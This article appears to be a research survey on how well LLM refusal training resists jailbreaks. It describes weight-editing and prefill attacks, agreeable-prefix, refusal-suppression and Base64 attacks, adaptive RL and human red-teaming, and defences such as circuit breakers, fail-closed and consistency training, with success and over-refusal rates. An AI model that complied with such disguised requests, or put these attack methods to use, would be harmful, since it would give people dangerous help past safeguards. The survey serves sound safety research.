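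A shorter version of the study, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment." The evidence for this is fairly weak if "shallow" means confined to the first few tokens of a response. The generic prefill raised the success rate against SEAM by no more than nine points on the 8-billion-weight model, and the weight edit caused most of the increase in attack success. The results better fit the broader claim that the defences suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in place.

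Kuo and colleagues propose a defense called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the weight edit during training and makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model, much as TAR does with fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, ART lowered the success rate of weight editing on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to other defenses lowered the rate from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. Adding a prefill to the attack raised the rate against ART alone to 67%. ART alone also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

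On Llama-3.1-8B, ART helped only against the attack it simulates:

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

TAR's figure was 83% here but 26% in the earlier experiment on the same model and request set, so its protection may depend heavily on details of the training. Combining the two defences gave the best overall result, but weight editing still succeeded on 67% of requests, and an attacker can choose that method. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt and think truly robust open-weight models will need defences that remove the harmful knowledge itself.

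## Why does resistance to casual attempts say little about resistance to determined ones?

A casual test measures how a model responds to prompts that people are likely to write. A determined attacker searches for a prompt that works, however unlikely, and needs only one. A model can refuse almost every likely prompt and still give harmful help each time it receives an unlikely one that works.

### Average and worst case

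For a given harmful request, let $s(x)$ be the chance that prompt $x$ gets a harmful answer. Let $D$ be the mix of prompts that casual users write, and let $X$ be the set of prompts that a determined attacker can find within a budget. The two success rates are then

$$\text{casual} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[s(x)] \qquad\quad \text{determined} = \max_{x\in X}\, s(x)$$

A low average success rate across prompts does not limit how well the best prompt works. Suppose one prompt in a million always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 random prompts will almost certainly see no harmful answers and can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of such prompts work. That conclusion is correct, but an attacker who finds a working prompt will still succeed every time.

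Random search would take about a million tries to find that prompt, but determined attackers rarely search at random. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's testers built jailbreaks from 67 components, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations on hosted models, and 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations that experts built from the same components, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini. Both tests used the same models, so the difference came from how the testers chose the prompts.

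### Two proposed causes

The gap between average and worst case can be large because refusal training works better on some wordings of a request than on others. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons for this unevenness in *Jailbroken*.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" names competing objectives as one reason safety training fails. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. One attack in the paper tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model tends to comply because the instruction is harmless, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. This attack exploits through the prompt the same shallow alignment that a prefill exploits directly. Another attack forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

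Wei and colleagues tested both attacks on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, each alongside a control:

| Instruction added to the request | Harmful answers from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Begin with an agreeable phrase | 22% |
| Begin with a neutral greeting (control) | 6% |
| Avoid the usual wording of a refusal | 25% |
| The same rules reversed (control) | 0% |

The controls suggest that the content of the instruction mattered, and that the attacks did more than confuse the model with extra text. Wei and colleagues think the conflict is built into the usual training objective, which includes a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

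The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mainly because it couldn't make sense of the encoding. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to this attack because it was more capable, and Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix either cause by themselves.

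Attacks that combined several techniques were the strongest, with success rates of up to 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3. On each model, at least one of the 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests. The researchers labelled the answers by hand for whether they addressed the harmful request, not for accuracy.

The mismatched generalisation explanation is hard for outsiders to test. Wei and colleagues couldn't see what the developers had trained on, and one could say of almost any successful jailbreak that the training failed to cover it. Some of the gaps they found seem to have narrowed. In the 2026 benchmark by Maple and colleagues, encoding tricks produced unsafe answers 12% to 15% of the time, not much above the 11% for plain requests. Role-play and fixed templates reached 36%, and attacks that asked for the answer in a structured format reached 33%. Developers may have extended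 refusal training to encoded requests, though Maple and colleagues note that some models may have failed to decode them.

Combining techniques still seems to work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on seven categories of harm. One known technique succeeded in one category (14.3%), and a combination of three succeeded in five (71.4%). Shida and colleagues infer that the model had learned to handle each technique but not the combination. They also suggest, without testing this, that the combination overloads the model's reasoning about safety. The evidence is weak because each category changes the rate by 14 points, but it agrees with what Wei and colleagues found in models that were much stronger for their time.

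### How training on known attacks raises a score

Developers often respond to a published jailbreak by training their models to refuse it. Anthropic apparently did this with harmful role-play before releasing Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues tried several role-play attacks on the model, and all of them failed, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format, so it was probably reacting to the format rather than to any harm. It would have scored perfectly on a test made up of role-play attacks, yet other attacks got past its refusals on every request.

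The three large models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack in Maple and colleagues' benchmark may also have been trained on the jailbreaks it used. Such training protects against people who copy those jailbreaks, but a model's resistance to them is little evidence that it would resist new ones.

Safety filters can be much less accurate on new prompts than on familiar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy of the tested filters on public benchmarks, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% accuracy on prompts written for the study. The new prompts may have been harder, but another filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 percentage points on them. Filters are separate models, so this is only an analogy for refusal training, but developers can overfit both to public prompts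 in the same way.

Strong refusals of plain requests don't guarantee strong refusals of disguised ones on the same subject, either. These are some of Maple and colleagues' results, averaged over eight open-weight models:

| Category of harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
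| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The rates of unsafe answers across all 11 categories spanned 19 percentage points for plain requests but only 8 under attack. Models gave unsafe answers to plain requests for sexual content 13 times as often as to those about violent crime, but under attack the two rates were almost equal. Maple and colleagues argue that the disguises stop models from recognising the request, so refusals weaken most in the categories where they were strongest.

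Judge errors may explain part of this pattern. In a check against human labels, the judges wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. They can't have made errors at that rate throughout the benchmark, or every category would have shown at least 37.9% unsafe answers. The errors were probably concentrated in the unusual answers that jailbreaks produce, which would raise the measured unsafe rates under attack and make the categories look more alike.

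### Harmful answers that a test does not sample

Even for a single prompt, a refusal is only one of many answers that the model could have given. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tried to measure how many of the others would be harmful. They define the harmful reachability of a prompt $x$ as the total probability of all harmful continuations of length $L$:

$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y_{1:L}\,:\,J(x,\,y_{1:L})=1} P(y_{1:L} \mid x)$$

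Here $y_{1:L}$ is a continuation of $L$ tokens, and the judge $J$ returns 1 if the continuation is harmful. If a model refuses with probability 0.79 and gives harmful continuations with a combined probability of 0.21, its harmful reachability is 0.21, but a test that checks only the most likely answer would record a refusal.

Nobody can add up every continuation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{36}$ continuations of just eight tokens. Kapoor and colleagues therefore estimate the sum from a small tree of likely continuations:

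1. Starting from the prompt, the program obtains the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. It keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two.
3. It repeats this for each branch until the branches are eight tokens long, which gives at most 256 continuations.
4. A judge model labels each continuation, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

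For example, if the model begins to agree with probability 0.25 and then continues towards harm with probability 0.8, that branch adds 0.20 to the total. The program adds nothing for the branches it drops, so the estimate can be too low but not too high, provided the judge is right. If two tokens were always enough to cover 99%, the tree would contain at least $0.99^8$, or 92%, of the total probability. When the two-token limit cuts off more than 1% at a step, the tree can contain much less.

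Kapoor and colleagues applied this to 100 requests from JailbreakBench and four open-weight models. They first made each request directly, then put it into 18 jailbreak templates and took the highest probability of a harmful output across the templates.

| Model | Direct requests: harmful answers when always choosing the likeliest token | Direct requests: harmful probability | 18 templates: requests with any harmful answer | 18 templates: highest harmful probability |
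|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

All four models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on direct requests, but Mistral's probability of giving a harmful answer was about 100 times Llama's. This difference was hidden only because the test always chose the most likely token. If testers had drawn one random answer to each of the 100 requests, they should have seen around 20 harmful answers from Mistral. Measuring reachability is more useful for the other three models, where a tester would need hundreds of answers to see even one or two harmful ones.

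Mistral's 0% is also surprisingly low. In the HarmBench comparison, a Mistral 7B model gave harmful answers to 46% of direct requests, though that comparison used different requests and a different judge.

The results under the templates are more important for predicting what a determined attacker can do. Mistral looked by far the most fragile on direct requests, but both Qwen models overtook it, rising from 0.004 to about 0.91. Even a good estimate of all the answers a model might give to a direct request can therefore be a poor guide to its answers to a disguised one. To include the attacker's choice of prompt, Kapoor and colleagues define generative-attack susceptibility as

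$$\mathrm{GAS}(q) = \max_{x \in X_q} H(x)$$

where $X_q$ contains the original request and the prompts that the attacker finds within $q$ queries. This is the same kind of maximum as the determined attacker's success rate, but with the estimated probability of harm in place of an observed result.

The estimates do have some predictive value. For 30 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 answers to each of the 18 templates and had a different judge label them. Prompts with a higher estimated probability tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. Choosing the template with the highest estimate for each request made the success rate 2.6 to 7.4 times as high as choosing at random. Anyone with the weights can calculate these estimates, so both attackers and testers can use them.

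The main limitation is that each continuation is only eight tokens, or about six words, so the judge usually has to guess from the opening whether harmful help will follow. A model that agrees at first and then refuses will look worse than it is, and one that refuses and then complies will look better. For a reasoning model, eight tokens cover only the start of its reasoning.

In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues used the estimates to guide TAP, an automated attack, against a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The search found a working jailbreak in 73.3% of runs. When they also used the estimate to choose the final prompt to submit, only 31.7% of runs succeeded, so a promising opening often didn't lead to a full harmful answer. All the models in the study have 8 billion weights or fewer, so it's unclear how well the results apply to much larger ones.

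### Attacks fitted to the defence

A determined attacker can also study a defence before attacking it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that developers should test defences against this kind of attacker. The group broke 12 defences that their developers had mostly tested with fixed prompts or general-purpose automated attacks with small budgets. It used four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes, and human testers. For each defence, the group chose the kinds it thought most likely to work. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

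Only two of the 12 tests concerned jailbreaks, and the rest concerned prompt injections. One tested RPO, a defence whose developers search for wording that makes a model refuse a collection of known and automatically generated attacks. Reinforcement learning and gradient search each broke it on nearly every request. The other tested circuit breakers, which reinforcement learning broke on 100% of HarmBench requests.

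The reinforcement-learning attack used a model without safety training as the attacker and gave it the section of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works. The attacking model wrote a prompt, received the target's answer and a score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. It ran 32 of these sessions for each request. The score depended partly on the probability the target model assigned to a particular harmful text, so the attacking model could learn from failed attempts.

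Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring. The prompts that beat RPO were the same types that worked on models without it. One presented the request as material for a thriller. RPO's protective wording had evidently stopped particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

The result for circuit breakers shows how much the success rate can depend on the attack. In Scale AI's 2024 study, six automated attacks combined broke a circuit-breaker model on only 8% of requests. The two studies used slightly different sets of requests, but that can't explain an increase from 8% to 100%. The 8% was a very poor estimate of how well the defence would hold, even though it was a reasonable measure of those six attacks.

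As with any defence, it's much easier to be confident that a model is weak than that it is strong. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a model that resists every attack tried so far may still be vulnerable to others.

A model that resists a strong automated attack may still fail against people. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search. The competition covered only prompt injections, so the Scale AI study is better evidence of people's ability to overcome refusals.

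### Where the argument is weaker

Some adaptive attacks succeed far less than 90% of the time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive tree search succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts on three targets. Static disguises succeeded in only 0.17% of about 50,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of a similar number on Fable 5. The adaptive attack therefore succeeded about 30 times as often or more, which made the static test a poor guide to the adaptive attack's success. An attacker would still have needed about 11 to 20 adaptive attempts per success on average. These are hosted models, so their outer safeguards may have blocked some of the attacks.

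Weak tests can also help rank models, even when they badly underestimate how often a stronger attack will succeed. In FAR.AI's comparison, random and expert-built jailbreaks succeeded in very similar patterns across the five subject areas on Grok and Gemini, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. However, both sets were static and used the same components, so the correlation may not extend to adaptive attacks.

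The relationship is looser when the two tests differ more. In Cisco's test of eight open-weight models, the rank correlation between single-message and conversation success rates works out at about 0.6. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compares direct requests with jailbreaks:

| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.33% | 3.53% |
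| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |

The model that did worst on direct requests also did worst under attack, so a bad result on a casual test is a useful warning. A good result is less informative. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than Gemini on direct requests but worse under attack. Most models now refuse nearly every direct request involving the most serious harms, so casual tests can hardly be used to rank them on those harms.

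Most people who ask for harmful help don't have the large amounts of computing power and detailed knowledge of the defence that Nasr and colleagues assumed. Although Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, they still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Refusals that stop only casual attempts are useful in the same way. How useful they are depends on how many people give up after a refusal rather than look for a jailbreak, which success rates on a fixed list of requests can't measure.

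## Can training make refusals hold against stronger attacks?

Extra safety training can make refusals hold against some strong attacks, including automated ones that researchers trained against the hardened model. But the best-known defences of 2023 and 2024 failed against new kinds of attack, and researchers have so far tested their successors against fewer kinds. Most of these methods also make the model refuse more harmless requests or do worse at ordinary tasks.

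### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. If $x$ is a harmful request, $r$ a refusal and $\delta$ the change that the attack makes, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,-\log P_\theta(r\mid x,\delta)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the change that makes a refusal least likely. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the refusal likely again. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attack may make, so it largely determines what the model learns to withstand.

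Early adversarial training for language models used attacks that changed the text of the prompt. HarmBench's model trained against GCG remained vulnerable to TAP, and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, trained on prompts in ordinary language, became more vulnerable to gradient search. This kind of training seems to protect reliably only against attacks like the ones it used. It is also slow, because the attack has to be run repeatedly as the model changes.

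Later methods change numbers inside the model instead of the words in a prompt. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activity in the layers above. Searching for these changes takes far fewer steps than GCG, though each weight update still needs about 11 times as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning. The changes don't have to match any real prompt, but researchers hope that a model that withstands them will also withstand the changes a jailbreak causes. In Scale AI's 2024 study, LAT held up much better against automated attacks than against skilled human attackers.

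### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a method that targets the model's internal states while it produces harmful text. Let $h_0$ be the original model's internal state and $h$ the state of the model in training. For harmful texts $x_s$ and harmless texts $x_r$, the training minimises

$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert$$

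The first term pushes the states for harmful text away from their original direction, so an answer that turns harmful tends to break down into nonsense. The second term keeps the states for harmless text where they were. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance between the two terms.

In early results, single-message attacks that the training hadn't covered succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. An attack that optimises the input embeddings directly, which requires access to the weights, succeeded 15.7% of the time on one hardened model and 9.6% on the other.

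Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported raising both of those embedding figures to 100%. The new attack used a different optimiser and starting point, and it sampled several answers per attempt. The higher figures show that the first test was too easy, but they don't show that circuit breakers are unusually weak, since the same attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models.

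Attacks through ordinary prompts took longer to become effective. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the conversational attack Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B, only slightly less than on the original model. Skilled people had already succeeded about as often, and a trained attacker later got past circuit breakers on every HarmBench request. Circuit breakers protected mainly against single messages written without knowledge of the defence.

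### Recovery examples

Qi, Panda and colleagues, who described shallow alignment, also proposed a remedy. Each training example contains a harmful request, the first few words of a harmful answer and then a refusal. If $a_{1:k}$ is the harmful opening, training raises

$$P_\theta(r\mid x,\,a_{1:k})$$

The model is therefore trained to refuse even after it has begun to comply. In Scale AI's study, DERTA, which was trained on a similar idea, was the weakest of the four hardened models against both automated and human attacks.

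### Fail-closed alignment

A newer method tries to give a model several independent ways to refuse. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that all six jailbreaks they studied, including ones as different as GCG and role-play, weakened the model's activity along its main refusal direction, by up to 83%. If refusal depends on that one direction, weakening it is enough to stop the model from refusing. Engineers call a system fail-closed if it denies access when a part breaks, and the researchers wanted refusals to work the same way.

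Their training repeats four steps, normally ten times:

1. The program finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. It adds this direction to the list of those found in earlier rounds.
3. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is missing from the model's internal activity.
4. It also trains the model on harmless prompts, with nothing removed, and penalises any drift from the original model's answers.

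If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, removing them from an internal state $h$ gives

$$h' = h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$$

The model can't use its old means of refusing during step 3, so it has to develop a new one.

Coalson and Hong tested this on five assistants with 2 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They generated new GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks against each hardened model. Their other three attacks used fixed human-written templates, persuasive rewordings and reversed word order (FlipAttack). They compared fail-closed training with CAT, LAT, recovery examples and DeepRefusal, a related method that removes a single refusal direction during training. The figures below are averages over the five models, except those for Best-of-N, which they ran on two.

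| Training | Success rate, six attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Conversation quality (0–10) | Best-of-N, 7,200 tries: Llama-2-7B / Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 7.6% | 6.6 | 98% / 82% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 41.2% | 4.9 | 58% / 12% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 53.6% | 5.6 | 22% / 48% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 40.4% | 5.8 | 24% / 8% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 38.8% | 5.9 | 20% / 10% |
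| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 20.4% | 6.3 | 14% / 12% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest average attack success rate, but it beat LAT by only 0.44 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Its main advantage is that it caused at most about half as many extra refusals as LAT. The comparison may overstate this advantage, because 200 of its training prompts came from XSTest and the test used 50 others from the same set. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell slightly, from 63.4% to 62.9%.

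Fail-closed training had some poor results that don't show in the averages. It raised Llama-2-7B's refusal rate on the harmless XSTest prompts from 28% to 54%. FlipAttack still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to the hardened Gemma-2-9B, while LAT stopped it completely on that model. But PAIR's success rate never exceeded 4% on any fail-closed model, and every rival method had at least one model on which PAIR reached 17.5% or more. CAT made Llama-2-7B more vulnerable to PAIR, whose success rate rose from 11% to 31%.

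Training on recovery examples had the least predictable results. On Gemma-2-9B it had almost no effect, and FlipAttack succeeded 82% of the time both before and after training. Coalson and Hong found that this attack cut activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%, and that restoring the activity reduced the success rate to zero. On Llama-3-8B, the same training cut the average success rate to 2.2%, but the model then refused 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

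There is good evidence that fail-closed training creates the intended redundancy. The researchers removed all ten directions from the hardened Llama-3-8B, and it still refused 99% of harmful requests. When they repeated the training but removed only the latest direction in each round, that model gave harmful answers to 97% of requests after they removed all ten. However, the last five directions were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, so it isn't clear what the later rounds contribute.

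The method also worked on a more recent model, Granite-4.1-8B. The average attack success rate fell from 46.0% to 1.9%, and the model refused none of the 50 XSTest prompts. DeepRefusal lowered the attack success rate slightly further, to 0.7%, but made the model refuse 62% of the XSTest prompts.

These tests were only partly adaptive. Three of the six attacks searched against the hardened model, but all six used standard settings and none aimed to suppress several refusal directions at once. The main comparison left out attackers trained by reinforcement learning and skilled people attacking through conversation, the two kinds of attack that did the most to expose weaknesses in the 2024 defences. The method wasn't designed to stop prefills, which still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the hardened Llama-3-8B.

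### Consistency training

Most models already refuse a harmful request when someone makes it plainly. Consistency training teaches them to react the same way when the request comes wrapped in a jailbreak. In the output-level version, the original model answers the plain request, and the model in training learns to give that same answer to the wrapped one. The activation-level version matches internal states instead. With $x$ as the plain request and $\tilde{x}$ as the wrapped one, it minimises

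$$\sum_{\ell,\,t}\big\lVert h_\theta(\tilde{x})_{\ell,t}-h_0(x)_{\ell,t}\big\rVert^2$$

over all layers $\ell$ and the last few token positions $t$ before the answer begins.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports large gains for both versions. On Gemma 2 27B, output-level training cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 3.5%, and activation-level training cut it to 13.5%. Over-refusal hardly changed. The model answered 74.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts before training, 72.1% after output-level training and 75.6% after activation-level training. This is a much better trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts than any method in Coalson and Hong's comparison achieved on average, although the models and attacks were different.

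The ranking of the two versions changed when the attacker could adapt. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) hardened five open-weight reasoning models with about 100 pairs of requests each. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each hardened model. Each attacker practised on 15 requests and made up to 40 attempts at each remaining request.

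| Model | No extra training | Output-level | Activation-level | MMLU points lost (output / activation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 1% | 1% | 2.4 / 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 1.0 / 5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 2.1 / 3.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 2.4 / 5.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 0.4 / 2.7 |

Activation-level training resisted attacks at least as well as output-level training on every model, but it lowered scores more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal. The attack success rates for output-level training may also understate how often an attacker who cares about particular requests would succeed. On the 15 requests it had practised on, the attacker broke the output-level defence of Phi-4-reasoning 67% of the time.

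### Training on the model's own answers

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, blame the weakness of output-level training on its fixed set of refusals. A model can memorise their wording without learning when to refuse. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model writes its own answer $y$ to the wrapped request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token of that answer. Training reduces the gap

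$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

If the model starts to comply with a jailbreak, the frozen copy gives those tokens a low probability, because it would have refused the plain request. The gap is then large, and training makes the tokens less likely.

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with output-level training on fixed refusals. They trained three open-weight models on 100 HarmBench requests paired with PAIR jailbreaks, then tested them with ready-made PAIR jailbreaks of other requests, and then with an adaptive attacker much like the one Shah and colleagues used. IFEval, in the last column, tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer.

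| Model and training | Static attack | Adaptive attack | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed refusals | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed refusals | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
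| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fixed refusals | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The two methods scored almost equally well on the static test and differed clearly only under the adaptive attack. The size of that difference is a little uncertain because the paper's text gives lower success rates for the adaptive attack against fixed refusals than its detailed results do.

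The title's claim of "minimal capability degradation" is too generous. OPCT lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and all three models became worse at following instructions, by 8 to 16 points. OPCT did less damage than training on fixed refusals in most cases, but that was sometimes a weak comparison, because the latter left gpt-oss-20b nearly unable to answer science or mathematics questions. That model's perfect record against attacks therefore means little. In Shah and colleagues' test, the same kind of training lowered gpt-oss-20b's MMLU score by only 2.4 points, which suggests that the training settings caused the collapse.

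Han and colleagues also report that the fixed refusals caused far more over-refusal on gpt-oss-20b, but they give no over-refusal rates for any of the models trained against jailbreaks, which is a serious gap.

The near-zero success rates under adaptive attack are still the strongest result for any training method here. The main doubt is whether the attacker was good enough. Neither study let its attacker practise on weakened versions of the target. Burzyński and colleagues did this to get past refusals that gave their attacker nothing to learn from. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) describes a similar trained attacker as reliably reaching high success rates even under strong defences.

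### Whether reasoning before answering helps

Reasoning gives a model a chance to recognise a jailbreak before it answers, and in one 2026 test it made an attack much less successful. A researcher put ClearHarm's 179 requests into a single template that combined several published jailbreak techniques, and tried it on 23 models. An answer counted as a success only if it received StrongREJECT's highest score. The template succeeded on 99.4% of requests to the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, and on 23.5% with reasoning set to high. For the newer Kimi K3, the rate fell from about 20% to zero, and in at least 86% of cases K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning.

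Reasoning didn't protect other models. The hosted model Gemini 2.5 Pro used it to work out more detailed harmful answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which the researcher tested only with reasoning on, complied almost every time. When Kimi K2.5 did comply, it had reasoned about two and a half times as long as usual, sometimes arguing that the information was already public.

The template was also static, so the test doesn't show how well reasoning would hold up against an attack designed to mislead it. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that very long stretches of harmless reasoning can weaken a model's refusals. And anyone who runs Kimi K2.5 can switch its reasoning off, which leaves the attack's success rate at 99.4%.

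A broader study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), found little benefit from reasoning. It tested four open-weight models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, with reasoning on and off. Judged by the majority of 32 answers per prompt, the outcome (compliance or refusal) was the same either way for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model improved on both kinds of prompt. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-reasoning complied more often overall, including with harmful requests, and gpt-oss-20b refused more often, including when requests were harmless.

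Whether a model refuses seems to be set very early in its reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, and it predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with up to 88% accuracy. When they cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model write several answers from there, the answers were nearly always consistent in whether they refused. Later reasoning sometimes appeared to reverse the decision, but 71% to 92% of those reversals had no significant effect on the answer.

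This may help explain why activation-level consistency training worked so well for Shah and colleagues. The training acts on the model's state just before the reasoning begins. When they replaced the hardened models' reasoning with arguments for compliance, the models still refused at least 98% of the time.

Attempts to make models' reasoning safer have mostly just produced more refusals. Ri and colleagues tested nine such defences, three that insert safety reminders while the model reasons and six that train it further. None reduced both compliance with harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones on any of the four models. The reminders cut Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to between 31% and 38%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to between 44% and 49%. One training method, STAR-1, had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20b, cutting refusals of harmless prompts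 from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%.

These results don't contradict the Kimi test. The four models are much smaller than Kimi K2.5, and their developers may not have trained them to look for jailbreaks as they reason. The Kimi test also included no harmless requests in the same template, so some of the improvement could have come from the model refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak.

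## What is a robust refusal worth if it can be removed?

Even the best refusal training protects a downloaded model only until someone edits or fine-tunes it. Some researchers conclude that developers should decide whether to publish a model based on what it could do without refusals. Others argue that refusals are still worth having because many people will give up when a model refuses.

### Judging a model without its refusals

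Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the risk of a release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first.

Only one attacker has to remove a model's refusal training, because others can download the altered copy as easily as the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

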